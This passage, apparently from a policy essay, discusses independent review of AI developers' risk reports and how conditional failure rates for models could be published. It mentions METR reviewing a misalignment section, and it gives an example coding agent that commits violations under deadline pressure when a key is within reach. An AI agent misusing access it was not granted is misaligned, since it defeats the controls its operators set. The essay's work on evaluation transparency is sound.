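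Independent review would help too, though current arrangements are limited. Anthropic's policy allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR did review the section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after feedback from Anthropic and report that none of their conclusions changed, but they worked only from the company's own report. Reviewers can't tell whether a developer left out an unfavourable test unless they can see which tests it ran.

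Attackers can learn from published conditional rates, but not from a single score, which situations are most likely to make a model fail. Developers could publish the general kind of pressure and the rate, and share the exact scenarios only with reviewers and affected customers. This would also help keep the scenarios out of training data. However, the public could not check the figures directly, so the reviewers' access would matter more.

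Most readers will probably look only at the top line of a profile. A developer that puts a grade there could print the worst conditional rate and the upper bound on severe failures beside it, in the same size of type. For the coding agent, the line would read "99.8 per cent overall, 4 per cent violations under deadline with a key within reach, severe failures below 1 in 1,000 sessions". This still fits on one line, and it would lead a careful buyer to ask about the agent's access to keys.
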